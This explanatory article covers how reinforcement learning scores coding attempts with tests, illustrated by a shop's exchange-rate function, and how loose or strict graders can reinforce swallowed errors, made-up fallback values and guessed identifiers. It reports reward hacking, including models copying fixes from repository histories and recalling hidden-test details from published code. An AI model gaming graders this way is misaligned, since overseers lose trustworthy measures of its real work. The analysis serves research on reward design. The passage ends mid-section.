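# The difficulty of scoring code in reinforcement learning, and how bad coding habits get rewarded

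## How coding attempts are scored and what training does with the score

A large language model first learns to program by predicting what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and source code. Its developers later apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program gives the attempt a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For programming tasks, the score usually comes from running tests. Tests are easy to run and repeat, but they check only the behaviour that their author thought to check. Code can pass every test and still hide errors, contain a password, or switch off the tools that would have flagged it. Whether training makes such habits more common depends on what goes into the score and how the training procedure uses it.

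### An example task

Consider a small shop whose invoicing program works only in dollars. The owner wants invoices in other currencies, so the task is to write a function that takes two currency codes, asks a paid web service for the current exchange rate, and returns the rate as a number. The service answers only requests that carry an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying customer. The program's repository (the folder that holds its source code and history) already has forty tests of the invoices. The author of the task adds five tests of the new function:

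- dollars to euros gives the rate that the service reported;
- lower-case currency codes work;
- the request contains the two codes in the right order;
- a rate that arrives as text comes back as a number;
- a currency converted into itself gives 1.

A training run executes these tests thousands of times, so instead of contacting the paid service, they call a stand-in inside the test program that returns a fixed reply. None of the five tests simulates a service failure.

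An attempt, which research papers usually call a rollout, is one complete try at the task. Current models work on these tasks as agents, opening files, running commands, editing code and finally submitting a patch, a set of changes to the repository. The score function, also called a reward function or grader, applies the patch, runs the tests and returns a number.

The five new tests are hidden tests, which the model does not see while it works. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 5,545 training tasks built at the Chinese company Xiaomi, keeps its tests outside the model's working environment and copies them in only for grading. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set-up that withholds the verdicts as well. The model can run tests it writes itself and see the output, but it learns about the official tests only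 through the score.

### Pass or fail

The general method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Earlier training from human feedback used a reward model, a second neural network that estimates how much people would like an answer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that gives a fixed reward if it can verify that the answer is correct, and zero otherwise. *Tulu 3* applied this to mathematics and to instructions where a program can check that the model followed them. Code can be checked in the same way, because a computer can run it. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than fifty papers and recommends using execution results as the main reward wherever tests exist, supplemented by other signals.

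When the task is to change an existing repository, there are two kinds of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass after the change. The five exchange-rate tests are of this kind, because the function they test does not exist yet. Pass-to-pass tests, such as the shop's forty invoice tests, already pass and should still pass after the change. Task builders often take both kinds from the project's history. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes starting from a pull request, a change that a programmer proposed and the project accepted. The accepted code is used as a reference solution, and the tests that came with it are used to check attempts.

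The score is then usually 1 if every test of both kinds passes and 0 if any fails. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the standard recipe for training software agents. *SWE-Master* (2026) starts with the same rule, then adjusts the score according to why the attempt ended, for example if it ran out of time.

Scoring an attempt by the fraction of tests it passes works badly for repository tasks, even though it avoids giving an attempt that passes 44 of 45 tests the same zero as one that passes none. In the shop's repository, a patch that changes nothing passes the forty old tests and scores 40/45, or 0.89. A patch that implements the new function correctly but breaks six invoice tests scores less. Xu and colleagues point out that fractional scoring can discourage a model from making changes. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with three different scores, all based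 only on test results. The pass/fail score raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repository problems, from 26.0% to 34.6%, while training on the plain fraction collapsed early. Their own method, which gives more weight to tests that few attempts pass and also credits intermediate states of the code, reached 38.3%.

### From scores to advantages

A score of 1 carries little information by itself, because the task may have been easy. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, handles this by comparison. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each task the current model produces a group of attempts, and the score function scores all of them. From each score GRPO subtracts the group's mean, and it divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread:

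advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes an attempt's content more likely in future if its advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. *DeepSeekMath* drew groups of 64 answers per question, while Ye and colleagues draw 32 attempts per task and Mohsin and colleagues draw six. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, explains that GRPO tends to need more attempts per task than older algorithms because the advantage depends entirely on how an attempt compares with the others in its group.

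Dividing by the spread gives rare outcomes more weight. If one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task in that round. Ye and colleagues discard tasks that a strong model always passes or always fails, but for a different reason. Such results may come from weak tests or from requirements missing from the task statement, as well as from the task's difficulty.

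Standard GRPO gives every token (a word or fragment of a word) in an attempt the same advantage. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) makes this explicit for pass/fail scores. If an attempt at the exchange-rate task passes, the line that parses the reply gets the same positive advantage as a badly named variable, a useless comment, or an API key pasted into the source. GRPO has no information about which of these made the tests pass, and can separate them only statistically, across many attempts in which they occur in different combinations.

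### Which features training strengthens

That statistical separation follows a short rule. Take any feature that some attempts have and others lack. Let *p* be the share of attempts with the feature, *a* the pass rate of attempts that have it, and *b* the pass rate of attempts that lack it. The pass rate over all attempts is then

*m* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Now suppose, as an idealisation, that each training step increases the share of any kind of attempt in proportion to how far its pass rate lies above the overall one, and shrinks it in proportion if it lies below. The share *p* then changes at the rate *p*(*a* − *m*). Substituting for *m* gives *a* − *m* = (1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*), and therefore

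rate of change of *p* = *p*(1 − *p*) × (*a* − *b*).

Biologists call this the replicator equation, which describes how a heritable type spreads when it reproduces faster than average. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives it for GRPO by treating each recurring way of solving a task as one option with its own probability. The equation takes the form above when each training step includes a penalty for moving far from the current model. Without the penalty, *p*(1 − *p*) is squared, because a plain gradient step changes the log-odds of the feature in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), and converting that change into a change in share multiplies by the same factor again. Dividing by the group's spread rescales the speed. Neither the squaring nor the division alters the sign, so the direction of change always depends on whether *a* is larger than *b*.

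The factor *p*(1 − *p*) appears because learning by comparison needs both attempts with the feature and attempts without it. It peaks at *p* = 0.5 and falls to zero at either end. A helpful feature that starts at 5% therefore spreads slowly at first and then faster. In the penalised form, it takes as long to go from 5% to 50% as from 50% to 95%. If every attempt contains the same defect, even a test that catches it fails the whole group, so all the advantages are zero and training does not reduce the defect.

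Suppose the author of the exchange-rate task adds a sixth test, in which the stand-in service does not respond and the shop's invoice must still print. The feature of interest is a fallback that returns a made-up rate of 1.0 when the service fails. The model makes eight attempts. Four have the fallback, and three of those pass. The fourth fails because it mixes up the order of the currency codes. Of the four without the fallback, one passes because it reuses the last real rate it stored. Half the attempts pass, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The advantages add up to 3 − 1 = +2 for the attempts with the fallback and 1 − 3 = −2 for those without it. The rule also gives 8 × 0.25 × (0.75 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5 = 2 for the fallback. Training therefore makes the fallback more common, even though the shop would then bill a customer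 in Tokyo at one yen to the dollar whenever the service failed.

With different tests the same fallback fares differently.

| What the tests require when the service fails | Passes with the fallback | Passes without it | Net push on the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice still prints | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | +2 |
| Nothing (the original five tests) | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| The function reports an error | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | −3.1 |

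Training makes a defect more common if it helps attempts pass the tests and less common if it makes them fail. If a defect doesn't affect the tests, training on average neither encourages nor discourages it, so it stays about as common as it was before. If the model picked up such a habit from human code in its first stage of training, thousands of rounds of successful practice will not remove it.

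For the same reason, a defect in a finished model's code is weak evidence of where the defect came from. A habit can survive training simply because the tests don't penalise it. To show that reinforcement learning strengthened the habit, we need the share of attempts that have it before and after training, or at least the pass rates with and without it. Even the pass rates show only association, because *a*, the pass rate of attempts with the feature, also reflects everything that tends to accompany the feature. If the model's more thorough attempts also tend to include the fallback, the fallback will spread because thoroughness is rewarded, until enough attempts have one without the other.

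### Where the idealisation breaks

The rule describes averages over very many attempts, but real groups are small. Suppose four of eight attempts have a feature, four of the eight pass, and the feature has no effect on passing. Of the 70 equally likely ways to distribute the passes, 36 give a net push of zero. But 17 give a push of +2 or more, so about one group in four favours an irrelevant feature at least as strongly as the group in the example favoured the fallback. These chance pushes cancel only on average over many groups, and in the meantime the share of attempts with the feature fluctuates randomly. Rad and colleagues compare the effect to genetic drift and show that its typical size shrinks with the square root of the group size, so going from eight attempts to 32 halves it.

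Real attempts also fall into more than two kinds, and plain GRPO favours the more common ones. Rad and colleagues find that among solutions that pass equally often, the one with the highest initial probability eventually displaces the others. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a related model, in which any initial imbalance among the best-scoring behaviours keeps growing. The middle row of the table therefore needs a qualification, because a clean solution and a sloppy one that both pass may not keep their proportions. If the sloppy one was more common at the start, its share can grow relative to the clean one's even though it never scores higher.

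A model uses the same weights for every task rather than storing a separate *p* for each, so behaviour that training selects on one task can appear on others. Barzdukas and colleagues taught a small language model to mix two personas on multiple-choice questions. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then ran reinforcement learning on A questions only, and the model adopted the Alice persona almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, although the questions under the two labels were identical. The researchers do not expect natural failures to look much like this, since they planted the link between the two behaviours themselves. The experiment still shows that reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour on tasks it never scored. A fallback that one test suite rewards might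 therefore appear in programs whose own tests have nothing to do with failures.

Some scores are also simply wrong. The KwaiKAT Team examined early training attempts and found that about 16% had at least one fault in the sandbox, the isolated environment where the code runs. In one group of bugs, wrong system settings corrupted the test results, in effect flipping the score on 6–7% of samples. After repairs, the overall error rate fell below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

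Rad and colleagues worked out how much of this kind of error GRPO can tolerate. They subtract the share of incorrect attempts that the grader passes from the share of correct attempts that it passes. If the difference is positive, errors slow learning but don't change the final result. At 0.5, training needs about twice as many steps as with a perfect grader. At zero the model stops improving, and below zero it gets worse. In experiments on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted scores, the change from improving to getting worse came at zero, as predicted.

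This reassuring result applies to random errors, but not to errors that favour a particular habit. In the calculation, every incorrect attempt has the same chance of passing by mistake. Suppose that the stand-in exchange-rate service occasionally times out, and that a test checks only whether the result is a positive number. In those runs, a function that returns 1.0 on failure passes, and one that reports the failure does not. The scoring error then creates a difference between *a* and *b* in the rule, and training acts on it like any other difference.

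Not every developer uses GRPO or gives each token equal credit. The KwaiKAT Team judged GRPO's credit too coarse for long tasks and chose PPO, an older algorithm. PPO can assign credit to individual steps, so it can penalise a faulty command without marking down the whole attempt. But it still doesn't penalise a flaw that neither the tests nor any other part of the score detects.

### Code quality and the tools that check it

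Calling the fallback or a pasted key a defect requires a standard other than passing tests. The usual reference is ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for the quality of software and other computing products. Its current edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), divides quality into nine characteristics, each with subdivisions. Four matter most for generated code. Functional correctness is the "capability of a product to provide accurate results when used by intended users". Performance efficiency concerns the time and resources the product needs to do its work. According to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010*, a short guide to the standard, maintainability is how effectively and efficiently the people responsible for the software can modify it, and security is how well it protects information, so that people and other programs have only the access their authorisation allows.

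The shop's function is correct if it gets the right rate, even on a day when the service is down. It is efficient if an invoice with two hundred lines does not trigger two hundred paid requests for the same rate. It is maintainable if another programmer can change the rate provider in one place, and secure if reading the source code does not reveal the key. The five tests measure only correctness, and only on five inputs. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) likewise argue that rewards based on tests leave out maintainability, security, performance and reliability (such as tolerating faults and recovering from them). Masud and colleagues add that these aims compete with one another and are hard to reduce to a single number, which a training score has to be.

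Programmers have long used static analyzers, which examine code without running it, to catch part of what tests miss. The oldest well-known example is lint, which Stephen Johnson wrote at Bell Labs in 1978 to find suspicious constructions in C programs. Tools that flag style faults and likely mistakes are called linters after it. More specialised analyzers include type checkers, which look for places where a program uses one kind of value as if it were another, such as multiplying by a rate that is still stored as text, and security scanners, which look for constructions that attackers are known to exploit.

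Robeyns and Aitchison assembled several such tools for Python. Pylint, a linter, reports functions with too many arguments, poor names and missing documentation. Bandit, a security scanner, reports weak encryption, commands that an attacker could hijack, and secrets written into the code. Mypy, a type checker, finds arguments and return values of the wrong type. The two researchers wrote their own checks for handlers that catch every possible error and for loops that never end. The whole collection runs in well under a second per attempt, so computing time is not the reason such tools are left out of the score.

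Analyzers and tests miss different flaws. An analyzer compares code with patterns that its developers wrote down, so it can report that a function catches every error, but not that 1.0 is the wrong price for a yen. Mypy would report no error in the fallback, because 1.0 is a number and the function is declared to return a number. Tests would still pass with a key in the source code, because the function returns the same rate whether or not the key is there. If the score comes only from test results, a flaw of that kind falls in the middle row of the table, where training doesn't tend to remove it.

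## How the builders of training tasks write graders, and where tests fall short

AI developers write some training tasks themselves and buy many others from specialised companies. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at start-ups that build tasks and at AI labs, large and small. Each task comes with an environment, such as a repository in which the model can run commands. Interviewees mostly quoted prices between $200 and $2,000 per task, and rarely $20,000 for especially complex software engineering. Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, estimates that the buyer then spends about $2,400 per task on computing during training.

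### What task builders check

The quality interviewees mentioned most consistently was resistance to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way the grader's author did not intend. One researcher warned that a model might search for a published solution, or look at later versions of the repository that already contain the human fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro, a public benchmark of repository tasks, in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking a grader against such tricks takes "many many iterations", though no interviewee said how many.

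Builders also measure how often current models pass each task. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, since a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. A task that no attempt passes may be impossible, and one founder would trust it only if a person had solved it without seeing the answer. Once models pass a task about 70% of the time, a lab might replace it with a harder one.

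Neither check measures the quality of working code. If the exchange-rate function works but has the API key pasted into it, the model has not cheated, and the attempt counts as a genuine success. Some interviewees were aware of this gap. One lab researcher said many solutions probably pass the unit tests (tests of small pieces of a program), but some are "nicer" because they make better design trade-offs.

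Even the existing checks are hard to maintain as orders grow. A founder said finding experts is easier than managing them and controlling the quality of their work. A lab researcher worried about contractors who let a language model write their tasks.

### Tests written for another purpose

*How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a discussion Mechanize published in June 2026, gives a fuller account of what goes wrong. The speakers are Max Niederman, the company's head of quality, Stephen Yang, a senior engineer, and Ege Erdil, the chief technology officer. Mechanize gains if labs conclude that cheap tasks do harm, so the account is partly a sales argument. The speakers talk about graders in general and do not discuss linters, keys in source code or swallowed errors. The only passwords they mention are ones that users type into a form.

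Erdil points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to warn the project if a later change breaks the feature, not to grade other people's patches. The author already knows the code, so a few checks are enough. A grader that uses these tests accepts any patch that passes them, though nobody writes them believing that a stranger's patch is fit to merge just because it passes.

He gives an example he has often seen in models' code. A user types into a pop-up window, drags the mouse across the text to select it, and releases the button just outside the window. The code treats this as a click outside and closes the window, and the text is lost. The usual test opens the window, enters text, saves it and checks the result, so the faulty code passes.

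Erdil also blames training for such code. Many tasks collected automatically from the internet have tests that check for something not in the prompt. A model trained on them scores higher by guessing what the tests will check. Any other work uses up its context, the limited amount of text it can handle in one attempt. Niederman compares this to paying an employee bonuses based only on whether their code passes unit tests.

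According to Erdil, the resulting habits persist despite instructions. Models often run a slow command and keep only the last ten lines of its output, then have to run it again because the answer was further up. If a user forbids this, the model complies for a few turns and then does it again. He thinks this happens because training doesn't penalize a ten-minute wait, whereas long output takes up context that the model could have used to raise its score.

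This fits the rule that a habit spreads if attempts with it pass more often than attempts without it. But the speakers give no pass rates with and without the habit, and they do not compare a model before and after training. Yang comes closest, observing that models are good at writing browser features that pass a well-known public test suite but do poorly on a similar suite for emulators of the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. Yang presumes that labs have trained on the browser suite far more. But browsers are also much more common in the text that models first learn from, which could also explain the difference.

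### Tests that are too loose or too strict

A test suite can be too loose and pass code that does not do the job, or too strict and reject code that does. When a suite is too strict, the usual reason is that its author wrote it for one particular fix. The five exchange-rate tests are too loose about failures because none of them simulates one. They would also be too strict if they required the function to be named `get_rate` and the task description never gave that name, since a correct function named `exchange_rate` would then fail all five.

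Mechanize's own benchmark shows how much a loose test suite can miss. It gives a model 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator. Most models test their emulators only by letting a game start, and the emulators tend to start games well but go wrong during play. Most of the grade therefore depends on replaying recorded button presses and comparing the picture with the correct one. Yang says a grader that checked only the start screen would give every model a much higher score.

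For strict tests there are counts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

- in 35.5%, the tests enforced details of one implementation and rejected other correct ones;
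- in 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the problem description did not ask for;
- the remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

One of the 138 involved making a diagram tool take account of type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test of its behaviour can run. In another case, the original pull request fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and the tests check all three, but the description mentions only one.

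The faulty problems found in the audit alone make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%. OpenAI's selection method was suited to finding tests that are too strict, because they make good attempts fail. It would have missed most tests that are too loose, because they let bad attempts pass and so make a problem look solved.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision; 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) were judged broken. Five engineers separately examined each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) broken. In one task, The Decoder reports, the description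 specified a single space but the hidden test required two.

The two reviews differed most on loose tests. The engineers chose them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. A reviewer can spot an overly strict test when it fails a sensible patch, but to notice a loose one, they have to think of a check that is missing.

These counts are for benchmarks, and nobody has published a comparable audit of a large lab's training tasks. But builders make many training tasks from pull requests in the same way, and Yang says labs pay less for a training task than for an evaluation task.

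The company Datacurve estimated how often these faults change a score. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes the method. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro, collected three attempts at each from ten model configurations, and had a judge model decide whether each patch solved the problem. The benchmark's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. For Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve was promoting a rival product, and judge models make mistakes, but OpenAI's audit also found that strict tests were common.

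Rad and colleagues calculate that a model would still learn from a grader with SWE-Bench Pro's error rates. Such a grader passes 76% of correct patches and 8.5% of wrong ones, a difference of 0.675, so training would need about one and a half times as many steps as with a perfect grader. But the calculation assumes random errors, and a test that requires two spaces rejects the same correct patches every time. Yang notes that, for graders in general, using more tasks does not average out a consistent bias.

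### How strict tests reward guessing

Suppose the exchange-rate tests call `get_rate`, but the description does not give that name, and only one attempt in 64 happens to choose it. All 64 functions work, but the pass rate is 1.6%. One success in 64 is enough for some of Barber and Denain's interviewees, so a builder could easily mistake the task for a hard but fair one. With a group of 64, GRPO gives the lucky attempt an advantage of about +7.9 and each of the others about −0.13. The only relevant difference between them is the name, so training makes that guess more likely.

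Someone who tried the task without seeing the answer would expose the fault, but the founder who mentioned such trials was talking about tasks that no attempt passes.

Erdil has seen models write in their reasoning that they don't know which identifier a test requires and should make a reasonable guess. More often, they use a name without any reasoning about it. Models can also remember the name instead of guessing it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors thought almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the published history of Django, the web framework that the task came from.

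### Two ways to repair a strict test

A builder can leave the tests unchanged and add the missing details to the prompt. SWE-Bench Pro does this with a section of requirements taken from the human fix. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit posted on the forum LessWrong, finds that these sections often require far more than the tests check. A model can ignore the extra details and still pass, so in that respect the tests are now too loose.

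The other remedy is to write new tests that do not depend on any one fix, as DeepSWE does. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark has 113 original tasks in 91 repositories, and each task has a hand-written grader that checks the program's observable behavior. A patch can therefore use any names and structure. But two patches that behave identically get the same score, even if one is clear and the other is too tangled for a colleague to change safely.

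OpenAI writes that perfect tests would verify the function completely, resist shortcuts, and ignore "unimportant implementation details". The difficulty is deciding which details are unimportant, because some, such as where the shop's API key is stored, matter a great deal.

### Scoring by similarity to the human patch

Some researchers compare the attempt with a solution that a person wrote instead of running tests. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) lists similarity to a reference solution as one alternative to tests. Masud and colleagues describe similarity as the usual choice for tasks such as code completion, where the code may be a fragment that cannot run.

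Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, applied the idea to whole repositories, because running thousands of projects is expensive and many lack a working set-up. Their raw material was about 11 million pull requests from GitHub, from which they selected bug fixes linked to a description of the problem. An attempt in the wrong format scores −1. Any other attempt gets a number between 0 and 1 for the similarity of its patch to the accepted one, which a standard Python tool called SequenceMatcher computes:

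similarity = 2 × matching characters ÷ total characters in both texts

The tool finds the longest stretch that the two texts share, then repeats the search to the left and right of it. Suppose the shop's accepted patch converts a price with the line `return amount * rate`. An attempt that divides by mistake, `return amount / rate`, differs in one character out of 20 and scores 0.95. The line `return rate * amount` computes the same price as the accepted patch but scores 0.65, because the tool can match only 13 of the 20 characters in order. On this line alone, training would favour the attempt that gets the price wrong.

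Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their score may keep a model from exploring different solutions that work equally well. They also tried a score of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. The average score was still close to zero at the end of training, because real patches vary too much for a model to reproduce one character by character.

Training on similarity still raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems that Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model fixed from 5.4% to 34.8%, when it was given the right files and one try per problem. Much of that gain came from learning the required format, which the original model got right only 12.2% of the time. A version trained to imitate worked examples is a fairer comparison, because it got the format right about as often as the model trained on similarity. That version fixed 29.6%.

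Later results for plain text matching are less favourable. In *Satori-SWE* (2025), training with text matching as the reward reduced syntax errors but did not improve the model's reasoning, and a learned reward model worked better. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares text matching with another language model's score of how similar two patches are in meaning. The language model's score led to better repairs, and text similarity was unreliable below 0.5.

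Unlike a test, a similarity score penalizes a pasted key, because the human patch does not contain one, but the penalty is tiny. If an attempt matches a 2,000-character patch exactly and adds 40 characters for the key, its score drops from 1 to 0.99. Renaming a variable throughout the patch could easily lower the score more. And if the human author used a made-up exchange rate as a fallback, attempts that copied it would score highest.

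### Why good code is hard to specify

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) write in *How to fully automate software engineering*, an essay for Mechanize, that it is easy to check whether a patch passes a comprehensive set of existing tests, but far harder to judge whether the code is maintainable or avoids technical debt, the extra work that a shortcut today causes later.

Code is hard to score partly because its quality depends largely on what it leaves out, such as keys in the source, duplicate functions, and unnecessary requests. A test writer must first think of the unwanted thing and then find an input that reveals it. Erdil gives the example of a password box that freezes when a user accidentally pastes in a whole document. Few people would think to test for that, and some defects, such as a misleading variable name, don't show up with any input.

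What counts as good code also depends on the repository. If a repository keeps its keys in a settings file and sends all web requests through one module, a patch that does otherwise is worse there, though it might be fine elsewhere. OpenAI's reviewers accepted that a model can often resolve an ambiguity by studying the surrounding code. The author of a grader has to study each repository the same way and turn its unwritten conventions into checks, even though the task may sell for a few hundred dollars.

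The harm from bad code also appears after scoring, because an attempt ends when the model submits its patch and technical debt shows only when somebody has to change the code. Snorkel AI's *SlopCodeBench* (2026), an interview about a benchmark in which agents keep building on earlier code, describes needless complexity growing with each round. Builders can also be slow to learn about their own mistakes. Erdil notes that they can test whether a grader is easy to cheat by asking a model to try. But if a grader rewards poor judgement, they may learn of it only after the model's release, from vague complaints that the model is annoying to work with.

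Experts also disagree about code quality, including maintainers who review the same patch. OpenAI used five engineers per task and a procedure for settling disputes to decide whether tests were fair, which is a narrower question than whether code is good. A judge model can apply a written rubric consistently, but the rubric may be poor. Erdil gives the hypothetical example of grading prose by whether it avoids the passive voice, which would penalize some good writing and miss most of what makes writing good.

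In the exchange-rate task, some qualities need only another test, while others are out of reach of any test that simply runs the function.

| Quality of the patch | What it would take to check it |
|---|---|
| Returns the reported rate for the right currencies | The five existing tests |
| Requests each rate once per invoice instead of once per line | A stand-in service that counts requests, and an agreed limit |
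| Responds sensibly when the service fails | A simulated failure, and a decision about what is sensible |
| Sends requests through the shop's existing module | A stand-in placed inside that module, which would also reject working patches that bypass it |
| Keeps the API key out of the source code | A tool or person that reads the source |
| Lets a programmer switch to another rate provider in one place | Somebody attempting the switch |
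| Uses clear names and helpful comments | A reader's opinion |

An ordinary test can simulate a failed service, but its author must first decide whether the shop should get an error message, yesterday's rate or an invoice without a total.

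## Errors that are caught and hidden

The made-up exchange rate of 1.0 is an example of a swallowed error, a failure that code catches and hides. An even simpler case can arise in the shop's database. This Python function looks up the price of a product:

```python
def get_price(connection, product_id):
    try:
        rows = connection.query("SELECT price FROM products WHERE id = ?", product_id)
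        return rows[0]["price"]
    except Exception:
        logger.warning("Could not read the price; using 0")
        return 0
```

When an operation fails in Python, it raises an exception, a signal that stops the current function and passes to the code that called it, then to that code's caller, and so on. If nothing catches the exception, the program stops with a message that identifies the line that failed. To catch exceptions, a function places the lines that might fail under `try`, and the code to run if they do, called the handler, under `except`.

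The query can fail because the network is down, or because the programmer wrote `product` and the table is called `products`. The line after it fails if no product has the given number. `except Exception` catches all of these errors, and the function handles them all the same way. It writes a warning to a log file, which a person may read days later but the rest of the program never reads, and returns 0.

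`get_price` returns 0 when the connection is lost, but 0 is also a legitimate price, for instance for a free sample. The calling code cannot distinguish the two cases, so after a lost connection the invoice goes out with the item at no charge. Without the handler, the exception would have stopped the invoice.

Code can also hide errors by substituting default values. The expression `getattr(order, "currency", "USD")` reads an order's currency, or uses dollars if the order has no such field. If every order should have a currency, the default is unnecessary, and it does harm if a programmer renames the field, because all foreign invoices then silently switch to dollars. Similarly, `rates.get("JPY", 1.0)` returns a made-up rate of 1.0 if the yen is missing from a table of rates. Other code prints a warning when it should raise an exception, then continues with incomplete data.

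### How a hidden error can raise the score

Suppose the model misspells the table name, and ten tests open the shop's order page. Eight check only that the page loads with the right layout and address, and two check the total. Without the handler, the exception stops the page from loading and all ten tests fail. With the handler, eight pass, so a score based on the fraction of tests passed would be 0.8 instead of 0. A pass/fail score would be 0 either way, but only because two tests check the total. If those two were missing, the misspelled query would score 1 with the handler and 0 without it.

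If the query is correct and the test database works, the handler never runs, and both versions pass the same tests. The advantage of hiding errors therefore depends on how often something fails during testing. Let *f* be the share of attempts in which the guarded operation fails. Among those attempts, let *g* be the pass rate with the handler and *h* the pass rate without it. If the handler makes no difference otherwise, then

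difference in pass rates = *f* × (*g* − *h*).

With *f* = 10%, *g* = 30% and *h* = 0, attempts with the handler pass 3 percentage points more often than attempts without it. The habit spreads under the selection rule, but about 17 times more slowly than the exchange-rate fallback, which had a 50-point advantage.

A badly designed score can reward hiding errors more directly. Suppose a patch earns 1 point for passing its tests, and a developer who wants careful code adds 1 point if it contains a `try`/`except` and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. A correct patch without a handler scores 1 − 1 = 0, while a patch that fails its tests but contains a handler scores 0 + 1 = 1. The handler earns the same bonus whether it retries a request or hides the error by returning a false price.

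### What developers have noticed

Andrej Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, complained on 9 October that language models are "mortally terrified of exceptions", however unlikely the exception. He wrote that he didn't know what labs were doing to the models during reinforcement learning, and jokingly asked people to sign a petition for better rewards when exceptions occur. He followed this with a parody in which a model divides *a* by *b* with absurd caution. One developer replied that all the recent major models insert fake values so that a function can never fail.

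Karpathy's post is an experienced programmer's observation, with a guess about the cause. He did not count anything, and the people who reply to such a post are mostly those who recognise the problem. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that month, excerpted in *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits*, he described models adding try-catch statements to nanochat, his own small project. He said they kept trying to turn it into production code, although it relied on assumptions he was happy to make.

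### How common needless precautions are

The most direct measurement is *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 200 pairs of repository tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ in a single fact that determines whether a precaution is needed. In 50 of the pairs, the repository for one task contains evidence that a certain failure cannot happen, for example because the type system already excludes invalid input. In the other task, that evidence is removed or reversed.

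The models guarded against the failure in 39.2% of runs without the evidence, and still did so in 30.2% of runs where the evidence ruled the failure out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took these needless precautions in 12.7% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 48.7%. A judge model classified the runs, and it agreed with human labels on 96.5% of 200 runs set aside to check it. The figures also include extra checks that raise a clear error and checks that the agent ran while working, so they do not measure how often models catch and hide errors.

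*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), a test of agents reusing neuroscience data, found that the agents were generally less likely than experienced researchers to write defensive code or verify their assumptions. A typical mistake was to apply a common convention to a dataset that did not follow it. This is compatible with Karpathy's complaint, because a handler that returns 0 doesn't verify anything either. A useful check would compare the data with a second source and stop the program if the two disagreed.

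*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports a related weakness in Java programs written by several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. The programs often threw a generic exception where a specific one would have identified the problem. The failure is still visible, but it is harder to handle well. Calling code that should retry after a lost connection cannot single out that case, and may end up catching every exception.

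### Whether reinforcement learning is the cause

No published study has measured how often a model hides errors before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI. They examined four checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. Among other features, they tracked whether the model caught exceptions and returned a fallback or let the program fail at once.

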